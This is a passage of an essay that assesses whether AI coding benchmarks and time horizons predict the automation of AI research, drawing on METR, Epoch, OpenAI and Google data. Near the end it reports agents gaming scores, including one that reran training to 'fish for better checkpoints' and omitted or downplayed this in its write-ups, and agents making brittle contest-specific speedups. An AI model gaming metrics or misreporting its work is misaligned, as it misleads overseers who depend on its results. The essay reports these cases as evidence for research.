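|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | None; the instructions set the goal | No quick check of a choice |
| Design ideas and specifications | Little; some tasks leave the method open | Judging a design takes an expert's time |
| Build code and datasets | Most of the suite | |
| Run training and keep systems working | Little | Needs a large cluster and real faults |
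| Analyze results | Little, and mostly as a step toward working code | A wrong reading can look right |
| Communicate | Almost none | Needs another person in the task |

Most of the gaps come from the need for automatic scoring, so the auditor should also ask what the designers had to exclude. They may have left out part of a category as well as whole categories. METR's suite covers building code, but a test can check only whether the code works. When METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix real software issues, 38% of its solutions passed the tests, but none of those that staff reviewed by hand could be merged without changes.

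Designers also have a reason to drop tasks that every model fails, since those tasks can't separate one model from another. Lewis points out that people tune benchmarks, often unintentionally, to whatever distinguishes current models from those expected soon. Benchmarks may therefore leave out a kind of work only because no model can do it yet.

Context is easier to overlook. METR times people who know the field but have never seen the particular task, while OpenAI's time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, are for an engineer who already knows the code. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer two hours and an insider 15 minutes. An agent that fixes such bugs half the time has a horizon of two hours based on the newcomer's time and 15 minutes based on the insider's. Both horizons are valid, but the eightfold difference between them comes from whose time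 is used and not from the agent.

Work can also depend on the agent's own context. Epoch AI made this point in a 2025 essay about why email remained unautomated when models could already write a decent one in seconds. Someone replying to a message about a job needs to know their own schedule and whether they want the job, and someone following up on a project needs to remember last week's conversation. Benchmark tasks supply all such context in the instructions. METR tried to measure the difference by scoring its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. An auditor could score the work being forecast on the same factors and see how much the two sets of scores overlap.

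An audit usually gives a range. Suppose a benchmark covers work that takes up 60% of researchers' hours, and agents succeed at 80% of it. If nobody has tested the other 40%, the success rate across all the work could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Even a small trial on the missing work narrows this range a lot. If agents succeed at 10% of it, the overall rate is 52%. Applying the benchmark's 80% to everything assumes that agents do equally well on the untested work, which is close to the most optimistic assumption possible.

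### What other domains look like

In July 2025, METR tried to fill some of the gaps with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which includes few new experiments. It uses nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

For most benchmarks, only an overall score is available, which isn't enough to determine both the position and the slope of METR's curve. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, about the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the score. It also allowed for guessing. On four-option questions, a model at its 50% horizon should score 62.5%, because it solves half and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly.

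The assumed slope has little effect on the estimated horizon when a model scores near 50%, but it can largely determine the estimate when the score is much higher or lower. For example, if a model scores 90% on a benchmark of two-minute tasks, its estimated horizon is about 25 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and more than five hours with a slope of 0.3. METR warns about this and says that any one benchmark's result is fairly noisy.

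| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | Six, including METR's own suite | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website as a person would | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Measured by another method | About 20 months |

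METR's own suite was in the middle of the software and reasoning group, with horizons doubling about every four months, so its trend was probably not peculiar to the tasks METR had picked. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Some kinds of work didn't fit the time-horizon method. On video questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but this would mostly reflect the length of the videos, since a question about a long film may depend on one scene. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. It also found that the price of a freelance coding job poorly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. A time horizon is useful only where longer tasks are harder for AI, so forecasters should check that this holds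 for work that benchmarks leave out before estimating a horizon for it.

### A lower level and a slower rate

In 2025, the horizon for computer use was low but growing about as fast as the one for software. The horizon for self-driving was growing several times more slowly. A low horizon and slow growth pose very different problems for a forecast. In an invented example, software starts with a horizon of 100 minutes, which doubles every four months. Work A starts at two minutes and doubles just as fast. Work B starts at 50 minutes and doubles every 20 months.

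| | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 107 hours | 6,827 hours |
| Work A: lower level, same rate | 2 minutes | 2.1 hours | 137 hours |
| Work B: slightly lower level, slower rate | 50 minutes | 1.9 hours | 4.4 hours |

At the start, B looks like the safer bet for early automation. Within two years A has overtaken it, and after four years B's horizon is about 1,500 times shorter than that of software. A's horizon stays 50 times shorter throughout, which amounts to a fixed lag. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which matches METR's own estimate that computer use was about two years behind. (The forecast itself needs more care in turning such a gap into a delay.)

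The auditor needs scores on the same tasks from at least two dates to distinguish A from B. It also helps to know what caused a low score. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which one better tool might fix. But METR thought inaccurate clicks might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read the page as text.

METR had only one or two benchmarks with very short horizons, so it couldn't say whether domains that start far behind usually catch up. It considered this question especially important for AI R&D because the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

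Data since then have extended the software trend to about a work week, at close to the 2025 pace. Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update that cover some of the missing work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

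Designing evaluations is part of AI R&D, so this is better evidence about the gap than any amount of extra coding data. But forecasters can extrapolate very little from a success rate of zero. Models could be just below the threshold or nowhere near it, and a zero doesn't show how fast they are improving. At this stage, a graded score or a record of how much work each design would need to be useful would be more informative than a count of successes.

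### The case for a common factor

Gaps in benchmark coverage would matter less if skill at one kind of work usually came with skill at the others. Chess is the standard reason to doubt that it does. Epoch AI cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that a time-horizon chart based on chess would have given the machines of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those machines could only play chess. Language models are different because a single model can attempt all the benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest.

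Lewis compares this with human intelligence tests, whose scores also tend to rise together, so that one number can summarize a person's results fairly well. Epoch AI does the same for models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

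Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties together from the many overlapping scores, and sets the scale so that GPT-5's capability is 150.

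Suppose that $\alpha_b$ is 1 and that one model scores 88% on a benchmark while another scores 27%. On the raw scale, before Epoch rescales it, the stronger model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker is 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. On a benchmark that is 3 units harder and has the same $\alpha_b$, the formula predicts 27% for the stronger model and about 2% for the weaker, though neither has been tested on it.

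This picture is attractive to a forecaster because judgment work might simply be one more benchmark with a high $D_b$, which models would reach as their general capability rose. Results on computer use fit the idea quite well, since that domain was far behind in 2025 but improving at the usual speed.

The correlations support this less than they appear to, because later models are better at nearly everything. Scores gathered over several years of releases will rise together even if the underlying skills are barely related, just as a child's height and vocabulary both increase with age. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of one another and check whether the better coder is also the better judge of experiments. That test would need scores for judging experiments, but work that nobody can score never enters the index, so nobody can estimate its $D_b$.

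Lewis objects that benchmarks may show only how models rank, not how far apart they are. The objection also applies to the index, because the distances it gives between models depend on using the same curve for every benchmark. A forecast of when models will reach a given level needs those distances.

Epoch AI's data suggest that AI progress hasn't sped up uniformly across different kinds of work. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight possible curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

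The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line fitted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. This is a problem for forecasts of AI research that rely on software benchmarks, since WeirdML is arguably closer to research than most of them. Epoch suggests that the difference may arise because the test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent training on working that way. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

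Epoch's main caution is that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

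So a common factor could be real and still mislead a forecaster about timing. A model with a higher ECI is probably also better at judgment tasks, but the index may be rising faster than judgment is improving. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold has the same problem, because METR measured the change on AECI, an Anthropic benchmark index (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

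### Horizons on work inside AI companies

AI companies can directly measure some of the work that benchmarks leave out, because their researchers already give it to agents. For its September 2026 post, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI's post of November 18, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, updated the method and counted the tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The first two rows below are OpenAI's results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two are rough estimates from drawing METR's curve through the midpoints of the two bands.

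| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is far shorter than the shortest task in either band, so it depends heavily on the assumed curve.

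*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The figures could also understate the improvement, if researchers trusted the agents more by October and gave them harder problems. Giving the new agents a sample of the tasks from March would show how much the agents themselves improved.

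*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, though AI was taking over some components of the work while people stayed involved.

Naam compares both companies' data with the benchmark trend. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons estimated for matching models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 with Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

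The 26.7 hours was converted from ECI scores into a METR horizon, not measured directly, and it looks too high. On METR's November suite, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is 7.3 hours. If it follows the flatter curve of Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is 2.9 hours. Dividing these by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives ratios of about 36 and 14. Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore plausible, though perhaps on the high side, and a ratio of 133 is probably too high.

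Even the figure of 33 isn't a like-for-like comparison, because METR checks that its tasks are possible, while researchers' requests may not be. Some are for a result that doesn't exist, or leave out something the agent needed to know. Naam's post includes a reply to critics who raised the problem of impossible tasks. If 10% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were, it would be 44 minutes. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this, and at that level GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data.

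The time estimates may also assume different workers. METR times people who are new to a task, while the estimates for OpenAI's work may assume someone who knows the company's code. If that person would be twice as fast, the remaining ratio halves. Naam's ratio of 33 falls to between roughly 6 and 10 after allowing for 10% to 20% of requests being impossible and then halving the result.

These adjustments are guesses, and a forecaster might reasonably choose others, but it's hard to find assumptions that close the gap completely. An audit would lead us to expect part of the gap, because OpenAI's internal tasks include much more of the work that METR's suite leaves out, and agents succeed at very different rates on, for example, monitoring training runs and writing inference code. A single internal horizon averages over these differences, so separate success rates for each kind of work are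 more useful for a forecast, preferably broken down by task length as well.

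## Does coding success predict success on research engineering?

Research engineering means building, running and optimizing machine-learning experiments once someone has set the goal. It is the part of AI research closest to ordinary coding, so if coding success can't predict success here, it probably can't predict much about the rest of AI research. A research engineer still writes programs and has a score to improve, but must also manage chips, wait for training runs, and work out whether a small gain is real or luck.

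A typical task is to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. The goal and the score are clear, but the engineer still has to find out which steps are slow, try changes on real hardware, and confirm that the faster script trains the model just as well.

### Why people overtook agents on longer tasks

METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on research engineering in 2024. Its tasks are also part of METR's time-horizon suite, so a forecaster who cites RE-Bench to confirm that time horizons apply to research engineering is counting some of the same evidence twice.

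Agents did better than the experts on RE-Bench when both had a small budget, but worse when both had a large one. The same reversal occurred on PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing machine-learning papers.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach and then has nothing left to do. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

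Suppose an agent makes a training script 12% faster within an hour and then finds no further speedup. A person spends two hours reading the code and then adds four percentage points of speedup an hour. The person catches up after five hours and has twice the agent's speedup after eight. Agents would therefore appear better than people in a two-hour test and worse in an eight-hour test.

If the model is right, an agent's results depend heavily on who worked on the code before it. Code that only people have optimized may have plenty of easy improvements left, but a second agent will find far fewer than the first did. So even if one agent is worth one person, two agents are worth less than two people. Each new generation of models would bring a burst of gains that soon fades. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and each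 human discovery gives agents something new to optimize. Still, a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate from the gains in the first week after a company gives a new model an old codebase.

### Research engineering tests in 2026

Some of the tests that looked hard in 2024 have little room left for improvement. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, collected the scores below. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models produced several of them.)

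| Test | What the agent does | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past data-science contests | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Anthropic's training task | Speed up the training of a small language model on ordinary processors | 2.9 times faster, May 2025 | 52 times faster, April 2026 |
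| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune small open models to score well on benchmarks | | 25% to 28%, April 2026 (people: 51%) |

A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to get a fourfold speedup on Anthropic's training task. Claude Opus 4.5 already achieved a 16.5-fold speedup in November 2025, so comparing later models with that human result reveals very little. The starting code is unoptimized, and a person who kept working after the first day would also get well past a fourfold speedup, so a 52-fold speedup doesn't show that a model is 13 times as good as a researcher.

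Large speedups can also come from ordinary changes. Cunningham and Shetty give an example from AlgoTune, a benchmark for making programs faster, in which a model sped up a calculation on graphs 142-fold by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematics library.

Agents look much weaker on PostTrainBench, where the human score comes from the fine-tuned versions that the models' developers released. Professional teams had far more than a working day to make those versions. The Anthropic and PostTrainBench results may therefore differ more because of the human comparison than because of the work itself, as the apple-picking model would predict.

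In most of these tests, agents work alone, but research engineers usually work with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models help with research engineering when people direct them. However, the pilot does not measure labor uplift, because everyone in it had AI.

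### The nanoGPT speedrun

Most benchmarks start from code that nobody has tried hard to improve. In the nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, people have been improving the same program in a public contest since May 2024. Contestants compete to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed prediction error on held-out text in the least time, using eight H100 graphics chips. By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

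Some records came from deep new ideas. The best known is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule for updating a model's weights after each batch of training data. It cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Other records came from changing a single setting or installing a newer version of a library. Shallow changes can still have large effects. One contestant gained about 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released tool for computing attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another.

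A researcher who classified the 77 records with Claude's help credited shallow and moderate changes with a speedup of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold overall. Since speedups multiply, deep ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5, or 11% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

Contestants took many of the early speedrun improvements from published research. Agents good at shallow changes might have made nearly all of the speedrun's improvements, but for many of them they would have relied on other people's inventions. The contest also measures only the time saved in the speedrun, not an improvement's usefulness elsewhere. Muon saved 6.5 minutes there, but it may have saved far more in training models thousands of times larger.

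Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human contestant:

- Hiverge replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%.
- Locus combined two operations on the graphics chip, for about 0.9%.
- Aster improved how the code reads memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and had the model train on short sequences first. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

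None of these is a deep idea like Muon, but they resemble recent human records, most of which are also small. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The record also omits failed attempts and how much the human partners contributed.

A more direct test came later in 2026, when researchers had six models work alone from record 78. Each had 32 H100 chips and a budget of about $10,000 to cover both the model and the chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but it disappeared when the researchers reran the final code. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

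To compare this with human work, the researchers interviewed two leading contestants and had a model estimate the effort behind every record. A 1% improvement seemed to take a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. They used this to calculate the budget at which a person would catch up with each agent. The table shows that budget under three assumptions about human cost, along with the equivalent hours of human work at the same wage.

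| Human cost of a 1% gain | Budget at which people catch up with Opus 4.8 | Budget at which people catch up with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120, or under 1 hour | $160, or about 1 hour |
| $2,500 | $3,300, or 22 hours | $2,300, or 15 hours |
| $10,000 | $14,400, or 96 hours | $9,400, or 63 hours |

The hours in the middle row are close to the coding time horizons of that period. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, at about 12 hours. So coding success may have predicted research engineering success fairly well here, at least to within a factor of two or so. But the estimate for Opus 4.8 ranges from under an hour to 96 hours depending on a human cost that nobody has measured well, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

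The result also falls short of Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort. A likely reason is that record 78 was hard to improve, because dozens of people and a few AI systems had already worked on the code. AI companies' own training code is probably closer to record 78 than to the unoptimized script in a benchmark. More recent models would presumably do better, but a forecaster would need to test them starting from similarly well-optimized code.

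### Kernels

The results are stronger for kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. A faster kernel lets a company train or run the same model with less chip time. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a method that continues training a model while it works on a problem, produced a kernel for the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Cunningham and Shetty report that the kernel beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task accepted the result as genuine and said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.

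This work has already moved beyond contests. According to Clark, Meta uses language models to generate optimized kernels for its infrastructure, and other groups have used them to write kernels for Huawei's chips. Clark also points out that no kernel benchmark is popular enough to give a clear trend, and that kernels suit AI unusually well because a program can check the result.

OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex coding tasks for inference, even though inference depends on fast kernels. This is compatible with good results on kernels, because an inference system has many parts that interact while users' requests arrive unpredictably, and making one kernel faster is only a small piece of the work. A forecaster who treats kernel results as evidence about performance engineering in general will probably be too optimistic.

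### When each attempt is expensive

Agents make up for weak ideas partly by trying many of them. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 helped, and together those cut training time by about 11%. Each attempt took around five minutes on one chip.

At that rate, an agent needs 35 attempts for each useful change. With five-minute attempts, that takes about three hours. It would take five weeks if each attempt took a day, and eight months if each took a week. Running the attempts in parallel would take less time but cost the same amount of money.

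People fail most of the time too. One speedrun contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one, a new form of attention, led to a speedup, of 3.1%. That is about the same success rate as the agent's, but the contestant gained about 0.10% per attempt, while the agent gained 0.016%, about a sixth as much. The comparison is rough, because the two were improving different programs and the contestant was describing a successful week. A sixfold disadvantage hardly matters when attempts use very little compute, but it could be decisive when each one uses a large share of a company's chips.

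Noise makes small gains especially expensive. Suppose that the running time of identical code varies with a standard deviation of $s$, and a change brings a true gain of $d$. If an engineer times the old and new versions $n$ times each, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For the gain to be at least two standard errors, the engineer needs

$$n \ge 8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

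If $s$ is 0.3%, detecting a gain of 0.5% takes three runs of each version. Detecting a gain of 0.1% takes 72 of each, or 144 in all. At the speedrun's 86 seconds a run, those 144 runs take about three and a half hours. If each run took a week, they would take almost three years of chip time.

Trying many variants makes the problem worse, because the one with the luckiest timing will look like an improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in the speedrun test. If 650 variants had no effect and the agent timed each once, the best would typically look about three standard deviations faster than average, or 0.9% with the same $s$. That is nearly as large as the real gain GPT-5.5 achieved. Rerunning the promising variants removes most of this error but requires more experiments.

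The relevant cost therefore includes the agent's tokens, the chips for its experiments and the time of anyone who supervises it. Experiments took roughly 70% to 90% of the money in the speedrun test, although the researchers thought their setup was wasteful. Cheaper tokens alone won't make an agent much cheaper to use on work where chips are the main expense. But companies are willing to pay a great deal. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

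Engineers can avoid some of the expense by testing ideas on small models first, but the benefits of some changes don't persist as models grow. A company may not know how a new training method affects its largest model until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

### Gains that don't carry over

The speedrun test also shows how a better score can overstate progress. Some of the agents' changes did reduce training time but relied on details of the contest. One agent stopped updating part of the model once the model's error was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time, but it would be a strange way to train a model for any other purpose, and the contest's maintainer would have rejected it as brittle. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping.

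That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At $2,500 of labor for each 1%, contestants could have achieved these gains for about $2,250 and $1,250, while each agent had a budget of about $10,000. The true difference is smaller because the human figures exclude the cost of chips and of the published research that contestants drew on, but the agents were probably still a more expensive way to improve this program.

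Memory is also a problem for any test built on public work. When the researchers started agents from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements and applied them. Anyone who saw only the times would have mistaken this for excellent research engineering. The researchers dropped those runs and started from record 78 instead, after checking that the models didn't know the later records.

Gains can also shrink when engineers move them to a larger system. Clark describes an Anthropic project in which a team of agents worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. At small scale, the agents beat a method designed by Anthropic's researchers, but the improvement did not carry over to a production model. Human ideas often fail in the same way, so this case doesn't show that agents' ideas transfer worse. However, the maintainer of the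 speedrun thought that most of the agents' changes to it, which mainly adjusted settings, would be less useful for other models.

Clark concludes from the evidence as a whole that AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. "Vast parts" seems right for work where the metric is given and attempts need little compute, and coding success has been a reasonable guide there. The case for "all of it" is much weaker because of the failures on inference code and the gap on PostTrainBench. A forecaster could apply the coding trend to the first kind of work and use a separate, lower estimate for engineering that needs large training runs.

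The evidence for a single trend would be stronger if an agent found a change in a small model and other developers then adopted it in their largest ones. Muon spread this way, from the speedrun's model to one about 8,000 times its size. By the spring of 2026, none of the changes behind the four records credited to AI systems had done the same.

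## Does coding success predict new methods and good research choices?

Research engineers work toward a goal that someone else has chosen. Research also involves choosing the goal, and some projects need a new method like Muon rather than a faster version of an old one. An agent could be excellent at coding and still do this work badly, for example because it never notices that a whole approach is wrong. In several direct tests published in 2026, agents' results ranged from clearly worse than people's to clearly better.

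### Six days on an unpublished question

One way to test an agent's research is to submit its papers to a conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, and one passed the first round of review. Even if each paper had only half the usual chance of passing, or 35%, at least one would pass 73% of the time.

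Reviewers also disagree with one another. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method it calls shadow evaluation. An agent gets the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's own authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

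They ran two of these evaluations. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the training data of a type of model that makes predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments, and full web access.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the tables paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. But the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so even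 people who study agents for a living had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

The agents' opening ideas were also good, and both sets of authors recognized their own early approaches in them. The agents struggled when an idea failed its first test. The tables agent went through six approaches in about 14 hours and rejected each one, relying mostly on artificial data. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

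Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Making small revisions is a sensible response to feedback on code, where a failed test usually points to a local problem. But a bad review of a study can mean that the data or the whole approach must be discarded, and neither agent started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

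Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the tables question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent did find real-world data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

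The original authors had months, and no human team tried either question in six days, so we can't use the scores to measure how far the agents are behind people. But lack of time can't explain why an agent would stop exploring after five hours or leave most of its money unspent, and these faults are the more informative part of the result.

### Inventing a training method

An unclear goal may have been part of the problem in the shadow evaluations. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a clear goal, which is to raise a score. They must invent a post-training method that beats Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method that humans recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics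 chip) and no internet access.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably learned in training | Highest score, from partly rebuilding SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably learned in training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results |
| Fable 5, second test | Had the full paper | Below the original |

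On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure falls to 15% after Epoch accounts for slower training and removes gains made outside the rules. Sol also seems to have copied its improvement from earlier methods.

The last three rows are in some ways more surprising, because these models fell short even though they didn't have to invent anything. This means having the idea isn't the only difficulty. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works because its first attempts went badly. The agents in the shadow evaluations made much the same mistake when they dropped good hypotheses after weak tests.

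When Sol and Fable 5 couldn't make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The two tests differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the difference in behavior is that only Epoch's agents had a number to raise. A company that gives agents clear targets to get more out of them may therefore have to check their results more carefully.

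Epoch chose SDPO after it had already succeeded, and most researchers who set out to invent a training method don't produce anything comparable, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a researcher. A fairer comparison would give several people the same 3,000 GPU-hours. The test is decent evidence that these models can't match a good recent invention on demand, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical researcher.

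Other tests suggest that agents sometimes have new ideas when they have a score to guide them. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training, while Fable introduced ideas that weren't in the starting code. The company Prime Intellect has agents search for a better optimizer in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record is 2,600. They also have the advantage of knowing that a better method exists, which a researcher working on an open problem can't be sure of.

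Reliability is the other difficulty. In *ResearchGym*, which tests agents on real research problems, a GPT-5 agent improved on existing methods in only 1 of 15 attempts. But one run beat the solution in a paper that a major conference had highlighted in 2025. GPT-5 is now an old model, and current models would probably succeed more often. Even a low success rate can be useful if failures are easy to recognize and each attempt uses little compute. But in Epoch's test, someone had to check every claim, and the experiments used thousands of dollars of chip time.

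### Two measures of research taste

Two benchmarks give opposite impressions of models' research taste. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

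*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and about 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which experiment to run next, and what the result means | Which of two proposals is better |
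| Feedback | Results from each experiment | None |
| Scoring | Efficiency in using compute | Agreement with researchers |
| Best result | 2.3 times the best expert attempt (Opus 5.5) | 60%, against 77% for people (Fable 5) |

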